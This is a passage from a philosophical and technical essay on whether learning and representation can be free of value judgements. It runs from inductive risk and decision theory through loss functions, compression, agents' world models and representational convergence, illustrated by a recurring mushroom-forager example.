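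It works less well for decisions made before a probability is assigned. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that inductive risk affects the choice of methods and the description of data as well as the final conclusion. She discusses studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Calling them all cancerous tends to overstate the danger, which hurts industry, and calling them all benign tends to understate it, which hurts the public.

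Suppose that 20 of the forager's neighbours have eaten a yellow mushroom. Two became plainly ill and three had mild stomach aches. If she counts only the plain cases, the rate of poisoning is 10%, and if she counts all five, it is 25%. She can report a probability either way, but someone who eats mushrooms only when the risk is below 20% would eat this one at the first estimate and not at the second. She could avoid choosing by giving each stomach ache a 50% chance of being due to poison, which makes the estimate 17.5%. But the 50% is also a judgement, and she could keep examining it for as long as she had time.

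*Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that an idealised Bayesian scientist needn't make non-epistemic value judgements in any way that undermines the value-free ideal, although in some cases the scientist should make them. This seems to locate the difficulty correctly. Inductive risk leaves the separation of belief from utility intact in principle, since an ideal reasoner would have unlimited time. But it shows that anyone who has to stop inquiring at some point needs a reason to stop, and the consequences of being wrong are an obvious one.

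The form of a report can have a similar effect. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at how scientists must present their results to policymakers. If the village allows the forager only three signs, "safe", "doubtful" and "dangerous", she has to choose one for a mushroom with a 12% chance of being poisonous, and the probability alone doesn't determine which. Others still think the ideal is worth pursuing. Rivkah Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* (2024) argues for avoiding inductive risk where possible, because letting values into conclusions is in tension with principles of scientific ethics.

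### Whether anyone can separate the two in practice

Eric Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, accepts that probabilities and utilities are distinct but holds that nobody can separate them in practice. In his example, a pedestrian sees a truck coming and asks an expert whether there is time to cross. To answer yes or no, the expert must estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the pedestrian's life against getting across. Winsberg thinks the expert may be unable to say how much each consideration contributed, and an observer who hears only the answer can't tell either. He also denies that Jeffrey ever thought scientists could become free of values by reporting probabilities.

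Winsberg's main case is a computer model of what a minimum price for alcohol would do in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Ten groups would have let them see whether money was moving from the poorest tenth of the population to the next poorest. Someone who thought it terrible to impoverish the poorest tenth would want ten groups. Someone who cared mostly about saving lives might prefer five, to avoid distracting people from a policy that the model predicted would prevent 20,585 deaths over 20 years.

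The example shows that values can strongly influence an ordinary technical decision, but they mostly affect which questions the model can answer. The number of groups need not bias the estimate of deaths. Winsberg also argues that a researcher who follows a convention, such as the usual 5% level of statistical significance, makes a value-laden choice, because the researcher could always depart from it when enough is at stake. This follows from his definition of values as whatever a theorist must posit to portray a decision as rational, whether or not the person has them in mind. Every choice involves values in that sense, but it doesn't follow that the researcher would have reached a different probability if the stakes had been different.

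The forager can test whether her costs affect what a computer program learns. She can keep the costs in a separate file, train the program by ordinary log loss, change the costs, and train it again from the same starting point. None of the probabilities will change. Nobody can run this test on an expert watching a truck. Winsberg could fairly reply that people designed the program and that their own judgements were entangled, so the experiment rules out the influence of interests on the training procedure but not on its designers.

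### Whether choices reveal beliefs at all

Winsberg assumes that a decision combines a probability with a utility, even if nobody can tell them apart. More fundamentally, an agent's choices may fit several combinations of the two equally well.

Suppose the forager is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if the yellow mushroom is poisonous and a ticket that pays £10 if it is safe. An observer might infer that she thinks the chance of poison is one half. But if the mushroom is poisonous she will have to buy her dinner, and an extra £10 might be worth twice as much to her then. In that case her indifference means that *p* × 2 = (1 − *p*) × 1, so she thinks the chance is one third. Economists call this state-dependent utility. In general, if *s* is a state of the world and *a* is an act, the expected utility of *a* is the sum over states of *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*), and

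*p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) = [*p*(*s*)/*k*(*s*)] × [*k*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*)]

for any positive numbers *k*(*s*). Someone can therefore divide the probabilities by *k*, rescale them to add up to one, multiply the utilities by *k*, and predict exactly the same choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann objected, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man might bet on her survival only because money would mean nothing to him if she died.

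Jeffrey's later theory, from his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, gives a probability and a value to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Ethan Bolker supplied much of its mathematics. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if *A* and *B* can't both be true, the value of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true.

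In the LessWrong post *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski describes a traveller who can go left or right and doesn't know which of two worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Demski converts one set of probabilities and values into another by rotating a diagram. A simpler conversion that makes the same point is to multiply each probability by 1 + *V*/2, where *V* is the value, and divide the value by the same amount.

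| World and path | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left World, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right World, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, going left has a value of 0.25 and going right has a value of −0.25. With the new ones, the values are about 0.22 and −0.29. Both sets rank all propositions in the same order, so the traveller goes left either way, but they describe different beliefs. In the original set, the choice of path doesn't change the probability of Left World. In the new set, going left raises it from one half to two thirds.

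The 1/2 in the conversion can be replaced by any number *k* that keeps 1 + *kV*, and therefore every probability, positive. If some propositions have arbitrarily high values and others arbitrarily low ones, only *k* = 0 works, and the probabilities are unique. Otherwise the ambiguity remains. According to Demski, probability and utility are then so intertwined that neither means much in isolation, and a probability may be more like a measure of how much the agent cares about a possible world.

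Commenters on the post were less sure. One suspected it was only a mathematical trick. Another pointed out that a traveller who already considers the path independent of the world has ruled out the new probabilities. This objection seems strong. The ambiguity arises because the theory uses only preferences, but a learner usually leaves other evidence about its beliefs. If many travellers made the journey, records of their paths and worlds would show whether the two were related, and the original and new probabilities would not fit those records equally well. Similarly, one can check whether about 68% of the mushrooms that a program rates 0.68 are poisonous, at least where its reports don't affect what happens.

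Two descriptions that fit the same choices may also differ as accounts of a mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers several theories that determine the same preferences and argues that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. So the result is mainly a warning against inferring what an agent believes or wants from what it chooses.

### Whether a loss is really a belief

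The argument so far has treated a loss function as a statement about which errors matter. Oliver Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, proposes that choosing a loss is choosing a model of the situation. This would help anyone who wants to keep interests out of learning, because people can test whether a model is accurate, but it seems they can't test a preference for one loss over another.

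A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of probability claims about some variables, with a number β for each claim that measures the modeller's confidence in it. The claims may conflict. To measure the conflict, one looks for the single distribution μ that fits them all best:

inconsistency = the smallest possible value, over all μ, of Σ βᵢ*D*(μ ‖ *p*ᵢ).

Here *D*(μ ‖ *p*) is the relative entropy, the average of ln(μ/*p*) under μ. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they diverge.

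Suppose the forager's program gives a red cap a 0.68 probability of being poisonous, and she then learns for certain that it is poisonous. The best-fitting μ must give poison a probability of 1, so the inconsistency is ln(1/0.68) = 0.39, which is the log loss. Richardson proves that the same holds for a whole dataset, apart from a constant that depends only on the data, if the modeller has infinite confidence in the data. Engineers who train with log loss (also called cross-entropy) in effect treat the records as exactly right.

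Squared error comes from a different model, in which the predictions and the labels both have bell-shaped noise of a fixed width. The relative entropy between two bell curves with variance 1 and means a distance *d* apart is *d*²/2. Absolute loss corresponds to noise with a sharper peak and fatter tails, whose density is proportional to exp(−|*y* − *g*|), because minus the logarithm of that density is |*y* − *g*| plus a constant. The forager's choice between 4 and 2 would then become a factual question about how yields vary. A bell curve describes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 poorly, which gives her a reason to distrust the mean that doesn't depend on her plans for the mushrooms.

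Richardson's approach can also expose a bad loss. Suppose an engineer has partly corrupted data and a simulation, and tries to discount errors by weighting the ordinary log loss on each data point by its probability under the simulation. If an outcome has probability 0.8 in both the data and the simulation, the best prediction under this loss is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94. We can tell that this is overconfident without considering anyone's interests.

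The approach has more trouble with the trader, who needs a total and so wants the mean even if the yields are badly skewed. The trader doesn't believe the noise is bell-shaped and isn't mistaken about the patches. Richardson shows that a modeller can write any cost into a model as a belief. The modeller adds a statement *T*, is certain that it is true, and also claims that *T* would be true with probability e⁻ᶜ whenever an outcome of cost *c* occurs. Costly outcomes then conflict with the certainty about *T*, and the inconsistency equals the expected cost, provided the modeller has infinite confidence in the original probabilities.

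Without that proviso, the disguised cost distorts the beliefs. Suppose the program says 0.68 with an ordinary confidence of 1, and the forager gives poison a cost of 2 and safety a cost of 0. The distribution that best fits the whole package multiplies the probability of poison by e⁻² ≈ 0.135 before rescaling, so the chance of poison falls to

(0.68 × 0.135) / (0.68 × 0.135 + 0.32) ≈ 0.22.

This is wishful thinking that comes from treating an aversion as evidence. Richardson himself calls such modelling choices unsavoury, and sees the trouble they cause as a reason to start with a good model and let it determine the loss. That is sound advice for someone who wants to predict accurately, but it doesn't show that every reasonable loss expresses a belief.

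Interests can also return through the learner's confidences, since something has to determine them. Many training procedures add a penalty for complicated models, and Richardson proves that the penalty's strength corresponds to the modeller's confidence in a prior that favours simple ones. His later paper, *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025), defines confidence in an observation as how seriously to take it when updating, as distinct from how probable it is. One way to learn a claim with confidence α is to move a fraction α of the way from the old beliefs to full acceptance. If someone assigns probability 0.5 to a mushroom being poisonous and then learns with confidence 0.6 that it is, their new probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

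Richardson gives an example in which the confidence plainly depends on a moral aim. A company wants a program to screen job applicants and also wants to discriminate less than it used to. He says its engineers should have low confidence in records of past hiring decisions, even if the records are accurate, because they don't trust those decisions as a guide to new ones. The company may be right to do this, but its interest in discriminating less then affects a number that looks like a measure of reliability. It would be clearer to say that the records are still excellent evidence of whom the company would have hired, but the question is now whom it should hire, and they are poor evidence of that.

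So Richardson's account removes some interests and relocates others. It removes them where measured reliability sets the confidences. Suppose the forager's estimate for a patch is 4 baskets with a variance of 4, and a neighbour whose reports have an error variance of 12 says 8. Under the Kalman gain, a standard formula for combining noisy measurements, she should move 4/(4 + 12) = 1/4 of the way to the neighbour's figure, to 5. The seller would have to make the same move, whatever he hoped the patch would yield. The formula minimises expected squared error, so it still involves a loss function. But if her uncertainty and the neighbour's errors both follow bell curves, so does her updated belief, and its mean, median and most likely value are all 5.

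## What a limited learner keeps and discards

The forager could keep the whole distribution of yields instead of choosing among the mean, the median and the most common yield, but only while she has enough memory. A learner with less memory has to discard some of the information, and what it discards may depend on someone's interests.

### Summaries that lose nothing

Some summaries are smaller than the data and just as useful. Suppose the forager wants to know the proportion θ of red caps that are poisonous, and each find is independent of the others. A list with *k* poisonous mushrooms among *n* has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends only on the two totals, so she can forget the order. Statisticians call such a summary *T* a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that once we know *T*, the remaining details have the same probability whatever θ is:

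P(data | *T*, θ) = P(data | *T*).

Her notebook lists two poisonous red caps and one safe one. These could have come in three orders, and given the totals, each order has probability 1/3 for every value of θ. So the order is no evidence about θ, and the totals give the same posterior as the full list.

A statistic is sufficient only for a stated unknown under a stated model. If red caps become more poisonous as autumn goes on, the order of the observations matters after all. Short sufficient statistics are also uncommon. In the 1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman showed that, under regularity conditions, only one family of models has a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as the data grow. Under most other models, a learner with a fixed amount of memory will eventually lose relevant information.

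### When one source is better for everybody

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one imperfect source of information is better than another for everyone. Suppose one laboratory test for poison is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time. Anyone with the better test can imitate the worse one by reversing its result at random a quarter of the time, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The 70% test is a degraded copy, or "garbling", of the 90% test. Nobody can do worse with the better test, since they could always degrade its results themselves.

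By Blackwell's theorem, source A is at least as good as source B for every decision-maker, whatever their prior and utilities, exactly when B is a garbling of A. This means that B can be produced by processing A's output, possibly with added randomness. If it can't, someone facing some decision would do better with B.

This ranking doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose half of all mushrooms are poisonous. A cautious test flags every poisonous mushroom and half of the safe ones. A strict test flags half of the poisonous mushrooms and none of the safe ones. The forager loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a miss, while the dyer loses 9 from a false alarm and 1 from a miss.

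| | Average loss with the cautious test | Average loss with the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Forager | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dyer | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The strict test is useless to the forager because an unflagged mushroom still has a one-in-three chance of being poisonous. That is above her threshold of 0.1, so she throws everything away, as she would have without the test. The cautious test is useless to the dyer for the opposite reason. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so a village that can afford only one has to decide whose losses matter more.

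### One bit for four mushrooms

Memory presents the same problem. Suppose red flat, red conical, brown flat and brown conical mushrooms are equally common, and the forager can store only one bit (a yes or no) about each mushroom she sees. Later someone will ask her about its colour or shape.

| What the bit records | Right about colour | Right about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | 50% | 100% |
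| Whether it is both red and flat | 75% | 75% |
| Whether it is red and flat or brown and conical | 50% | 50% |

With the colour question, she gets the colour right for three of the four kinds, which is where the 75% comes from. A "yes" means the mushroom is red. A "no" leaves three kinds, two of them brown, so she guesses brown and is right about those two.

None of the top three options beats the others on both questions. If a share *w* of the questions are about colour, storing colour gives the right answer with probability (1 + *w*)/2, storing shape with probability 1 − *w*/2, and storing "red and flat" with probability 3/4. Colour is best if *w* is above one half, and shape is best if it is below. When *w* is exactly one half, all three are right equally often, but someone who needs at least 70% accuracy on each question should store "red and flat". The mushrooms don't determine *w*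 or how much error is tolerable. With two bits, she could store both colour and shape and beat every row of the table.

The choice doesn't depend only on interests, though. Nobody who faces only these two questions should choose the last row, however they rank the questions. The conflict also shrinks if colour and shape are correlated. Suppose 40% of the mushrooms are red and flat, 40% are brown and conical, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. Storing colour then gives the right shape 80% of the time. If the correlation were perfect, one bit would answer both questions, and the forager wouldn't need to know which one was coming. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is in effect the claim that much of the world has this kind of redundancy.

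### Who chooses the distortion

Claude Shannon gave the general theory of this trade-off in 1959. Let *X* be the original and *X̂* the learner's reconstruction of it. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *X̂*) is the average number of bits that one of them reveals about the other. A distortion measure *d*(*x*, *x̂*) gives a number for how bad it is to remember *x* as *x̂*. The rate-distortion function is then

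*R*(*D*) = the smallest *I*(*X*; *X̂*) for which the average of *d*(*X*, *X̂*) is at most *D*.

The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per item that a learner needs to keep average distortion at or below *D*. It depends on how common each item is and on the distortion measure *d*, which somebody has to choose. If *d* counts only mistakes about colour, the forager needs one bit per mushroom to avoid them all and can forget shape.

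If *d* is instead the share of mistakes across both questions, then for *D* up to one half

*R*(*D*) = 2(1 − *h*(*D*)), where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

Setting this equal to one bit gives *D* ≈ 0.11. So she could be right about 89% of the time on both questions, rather than 75%, if she encoded long lists of mushrooms together instead of giving each its own bit. Encoding them together makes the trade-off less severe, but it doesn't determine which *d* she should use. Designers of audio formats such as MP3 chose a distortion measure to suit human ears, and a format for bats would need a different one.

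Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek tried to avoid choosing a distortion measure by hand. Their information bottleneck, from 1999, looks for a summary *T* of *X* that minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − β*I*(*T*; *Y*).

The learner's score is the number of bits it keeps about *X* minus β times the number of bits that *T* provides about a relevant variable *Y*, and a lower score is better. Suppose that colour determines whether a mushroom is poisonous, shape determines how well it sells, and β is 2. If *Y* is poison, keeping colour scores 1 − 2 = −1, keeping nothing scores 0, keeping both features scores 2 − 2 = 0, and keeping shape scores 1, so the learner keeps colour. If *Y* is the selling price, it keeps shape.

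The method replaces the choice of *d* with a choice of *Y* and β. It still has an implicit distortion measure, because it in effect penalises a summary by how much worse it predicts *Y* under log loss. Someone must still choose *Y* even as β grows without limit, when the best summary keeps everything in *X* that bears on *Y* and is therefore a sufficient statistic for *Y*.

### Models that are right where it pays

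A designer who knows how a learner will use its knowledge can choose what it keeps and discards accordingly. In reinforcement learning, many systems plan with a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Designers usually train this model to predict as accurately as possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a small model should use its capacity for what the planner needs.

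A planner works out how good a place is by adding the immediate reward to the value of wherever it expects to go next:

updated value of *s* = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)].

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in place *s*, *v* is the current estimate of how good each place is, *s*′ is the next place, and γ discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a given set of value functions *v* if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

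Such a model can be very wrong. Suppose a path leads with equal probability to a barren patch worth 0 or a rich patch worth 8. A model in which the path always leads to a middling patch worth 4 gives the same expected value, although the forager will never arrive there. The two are no longer equivalent if she later wants to photograph the rich patch, so that it is worth 1 to her and the other patches are worth 0. The true expected value is then 0.5, while the model gives 0.

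Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. If the policies cover every action and there are as many independent value functions as places, only the true model remains, so a learner that has to serve every purpose must be right. A learner with one purpose can still be wrong about nearly everything unrelated to it.

In experiments on simple tasks such as catching a falling object or balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence led to better plans than models of the same size trained for accuracy, especially when the models had to be small.

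MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known application. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its training penalises errors in predicting reward, value and policy, but does not directly penalise errors in predicting the next state. The theory describes MuZero only loosely. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's learned model is not value equivalent. Its errors grow quickly as it predicts further ahead, even when it evaluates MuZero's own policy, and it predicts poorly for unfamiliar policies.

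Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much an agent's success depends on where its model's errors fall. They built a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the key's position, and six describe distractions, such as a wandering object. They added noise to a perfect model, sometimes mostly to the numbers that matter and sometimes only to the distractions, and used the same planner with every model. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time.

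They then changed the task so that a colour, previously a distraction, indicated which of two goals was safe. The models' ranking reversed, although their total errors were the same as before. No single accuracy figure could have ranked the models correctly for both tasks.

### Whether evolution favours truth

Animals are limited learners too, and some scientists think natural selection has given them perceptions that are useful but not true. Suppose pools of water come in four equally common salt concentrations, and a creature thrives on the middle two and sickens on the others. Suppose also that it has only one bit of perception, so it can sort the pools into just two groups. If it sees "less salty half" or "saltier half", its perception matches the real order of the concentrations but doesn't help it choose a pool. If it sees "good" or "bad", it always chooses well but cannot tell the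 least salty pool from the saltiest.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman calls this second kind of perception an interface, by analogy with the icons on a computer desktop. In simulations from 2010, he and his colleagues Justin Mark and Brian Marion had creatures compete for territories. Creatures tuned to payoffs routinely drove out those that saw the true quantities of a resource. The creatures that saw true quantities survived only when more of the resource was always better. *Objects of consciousness* (2014) argues that someone who sees a lion is responding to something real, but that it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion.

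Two mathematical results support this view. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) proved that payoffs almost never preserve structures in the world, such as order, when there are many states and many possible payoffs. For example, if a quantity has ten levels and there are ten possible payoffs, only about one payoff function in 108,000 never falls as the quantity rises. But this counts every possible payoff function equally, as Wolpert's average counted every labelling. Real payoffs are unlikely to be so haphazard. Similar amounts of water, for instance, usually have similar effects on a body.

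The "fitness beats truth" theorem, which Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published in 2021, compares two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The "truth" strategy works out the single most probable state of the world and acts on the payoff there. The "fitness" strategy acts on the average payoff over all the states that the signal leaves open. If one draws the payoffs and the prior at random, the probability that "fitness" strictly dominates "truth" is at least

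(|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1),

where |*X*| is the number of different perceptions available. For 11 perceptions this is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

The theorem is correct, but its "truth" strategy is weak because it discards everything except its best guess. Suppose a brown mushroom is safe with probability 0.6 and otherwise poisonous, and eating it is worth 1 to a hungry animal if it is safe and −10 if it is poisonous. The "truth" strategy settles on "safe" and eats it, for an average payoff of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. An animal that kept both probabilities and weighed the payoffs would leave the mushroom alone, as the "fitness" strategy would. Accurate probabilities are also at least as truthful as a best guess.

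*Objects of consciousness* also quotes and answers a more direct objection, that truth serves fitness if a tiger is charging at you. Hoffman's side never claimed that truth and fitness are incompatible, only that selection favors truth when it happens to increase fitness, so it matters how often that happens.

Marlene Berke and colleagues at Yale tested this in 2022. They pointed out that the earlier simulations gave each creature a single way to benefit from what it saw, whereas a person may want a stick for kindling one day and as a weapon the next. The stick looks much the same when the person's goal changes, so one fairly inflexible perception has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

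Suppose the creature sometimes also needs to bathe in one of the two saltiest pools to kill parasites. "Good to drink" and "good to bathe in" are each one bit, and together they identify the exact strength: the weakest pool is neither, the next is only for drinking, the next is for both, and the saltiest is only for bathing. A creature that perceived only usefulness would now perceive the true strengths, provided it had room for the second bit and its perception couldn't change with its goals. It would still miss any difference that didn't matter to any of those goals.

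### What agents with many goals have to know

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved similar results about artificial agents. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions even after its surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

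The theorem assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible after a very wide range of changes, that it knows which change has occurred, that the best decision depends on the surroundings, and that the decision doesn't alter the relevant facts. Given these assumptions, an observer can almost always reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. The observer does this by mixing different changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent switches from one decision to another. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible performance, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall. But the reconstruction covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the forager cares only about poison, an observer may not be able to learn from her decisions what makes a patch fruitful.

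Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. Suppose a jump between two stones in a stream succeeds 68% of the time. An observer asks the agent to achieve either at most *k* successes in ten jumps or more than *k*, and the agent's first move commits it to one of these options. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. The chance of more than *k* successes is about 60% for *k* = 6 and about 33% for *k* = 7, so the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at 7. From this switch, the observer can infer, without watching any jumps, that a jump succeeds roughly 70% of the time.

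More generally, let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.68 and δ = 0.1, that is about 7 percentage points when *n* = 101 and about 0.7 when *n* = 10,001. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes, with fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without any such model.

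Richens and colleagues note that they have shown only that the agent "contains" a model in the sense that its behaviour encodes one, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that performed well on average, even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves versions of the theorem that need only good average performance, and shows that an agent with an incomplete view of its world must keep some memory of what it has seen.

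Requiring an agent to meet a standard on every goal is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent which always acts the same way in the same state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For instance, an agent that does shopping tasks might have an accurate model of logging in and a poor model of pages it never needs.

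An agent with a single goal is at the other extreme. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much such an agent's behaviour reveals about its world. If every possible world is equally likely beforehand, a policy that is optimal for one reward function carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about a world with *n* states and *m* actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of such a world takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The number of bits is the same for any reward that isn't constant, but the reward determines which facts they are about.

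These theorems give considerable support to the idea that learning can be neutral. Agents with very different goals must get the same probabilities right, provided each has enough goals, and no agent's preferences appear in the result. But the theorems take the list of states as given, and the goals refer to those states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the true state. The result still holds because the goals concern the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. As Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction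 its goals never test.

### One representation for every reward

Designers want to train an agent once, before anyone has chosen a reward, and then have it pursue whatever reward they specify. Forward-backward representation learning is a prominent attempt to do this. It learns to predict which states and actions will follow others, and compresses the predictions into lists of *d* numbers. When a user supplies a reward, the method also converts it into *d* numbers and uses them to select a policy.

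Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation of this kind needs *d* to be at least the number of state-action pairs. A world with 20 states and 5 actions would need at least 100 numbers, and a continuous world infinitely many. If *d* is smaller than required, the error in the predicted value of the best policy can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

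For example, suppose there are two patches and the agent summarises any reward by its sum over the two. One user wants the agent to visit the left patch and avoid the right, with rewards of 1 and −1. Another wants the opposite. Both users' rewards add up to 0, so the agent treats the users alike and must fail at least one of them. If the rewards are 1,000 and −1,000, the loss in reward is a thousand times as large. A different summary, such as the difference between the two rewards, would distinguish these two users but treat some others alike.

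The limit applies to serving all rewards, but people may care about only a small and fairly regular set of them. Zheng and colleagues also designed a simpler version of the method, which learns what follows from the behaviour in its training data instead of learning about every optimal policy at once. They tested it on ten groups of simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, without further training for each reward. It was best or nearly best on five, and on average did 24% better than earlier methods.

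No method was best on every task. On tasks with a four-legged robot, the new version scored 645 and a rival called HILP scored 352. On tasks of moving a single cube, HILP scored 30 and the new version scored 3. The researchers suspect HILP does better on the cube tasks because it explicitly learns how far each state is from a goal, which suits tasks that reward only reaching the goal.

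## What training objectives leave in learned representations

A representation of limited size can't work equally well for every reward, but designers seldom need it to. They choose one training objective, train a model on it, and use the resulting representation. If models trained on different objectives all learned the same representation, it would not depend on the choice of objective or the interests behind that choice. Researchers have tested whether this happens, mostly with models of images and text.

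### Two measures of similarity

To compare two models' representations, researchers give both models the same inputs and examine how each model arranges them. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one model may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and the numbers have no shared order.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is one measure of how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Each input has *k* nearest neighbours in each model, the *k* other inputs whose representations are closest to its own. The overlap is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs.

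Another measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, one subtracts the average representation from every representation, then makes a table *K* of the inner products between every pair of inputs. An entry is large and positive if the two inputs differ from the average in the same direction. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖),

where ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

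The two measures can give very different results. Suppose three models each represent the four kinds of mushroom as the corners of a rectangle. Model A puts red and brown mushrooms 10 units apart, and flat and conical ones 9 units apart. For model B the distances are 9 and 10, and for model C they are 10 and 1.

| Models | Nearest-neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 0.98 |
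| A and C | 100% | 0.78 |

In models A and C, each mushroom's nearest neighbour is the other one of the same colour. In model B it is the other one of the same shape, so A and B have no nearest neighbours in common, even though their rectangles are almost identical. In the row for red flat mushrooms, the entries are 45.25, 4.75, −4.75 and −45.25 in A's table, and 45.25, −4.75, 4.75 and −45.25 in B's. The products of matching entries add up to 4,050, and the squares add up to 4,140.25 in each table. The other rows give the same sums, so the CKA for A and B is 4,050/4,140.25 ≈ 0.98.

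### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this to happen regardless of the networks' objectives and whether they learned from pictures or words. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are both shadows of the same world.

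Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between the two kinds of model, with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that a model that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because few will work for all of them. This resembles the theorems that agents with many goals must encode the same facts about their world. The hypothesis is also closely related to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, and is easier to measure.

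### How much converges

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. The first is that width can raise CKA by chance. If two unrelated representations each vary equally along 100 directions, their expected CKA on 1,024 inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.1, and it rises with the number of directions. The expected overlap of ten nearest neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the models are. The second is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

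Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. They then replaced each score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below τ.

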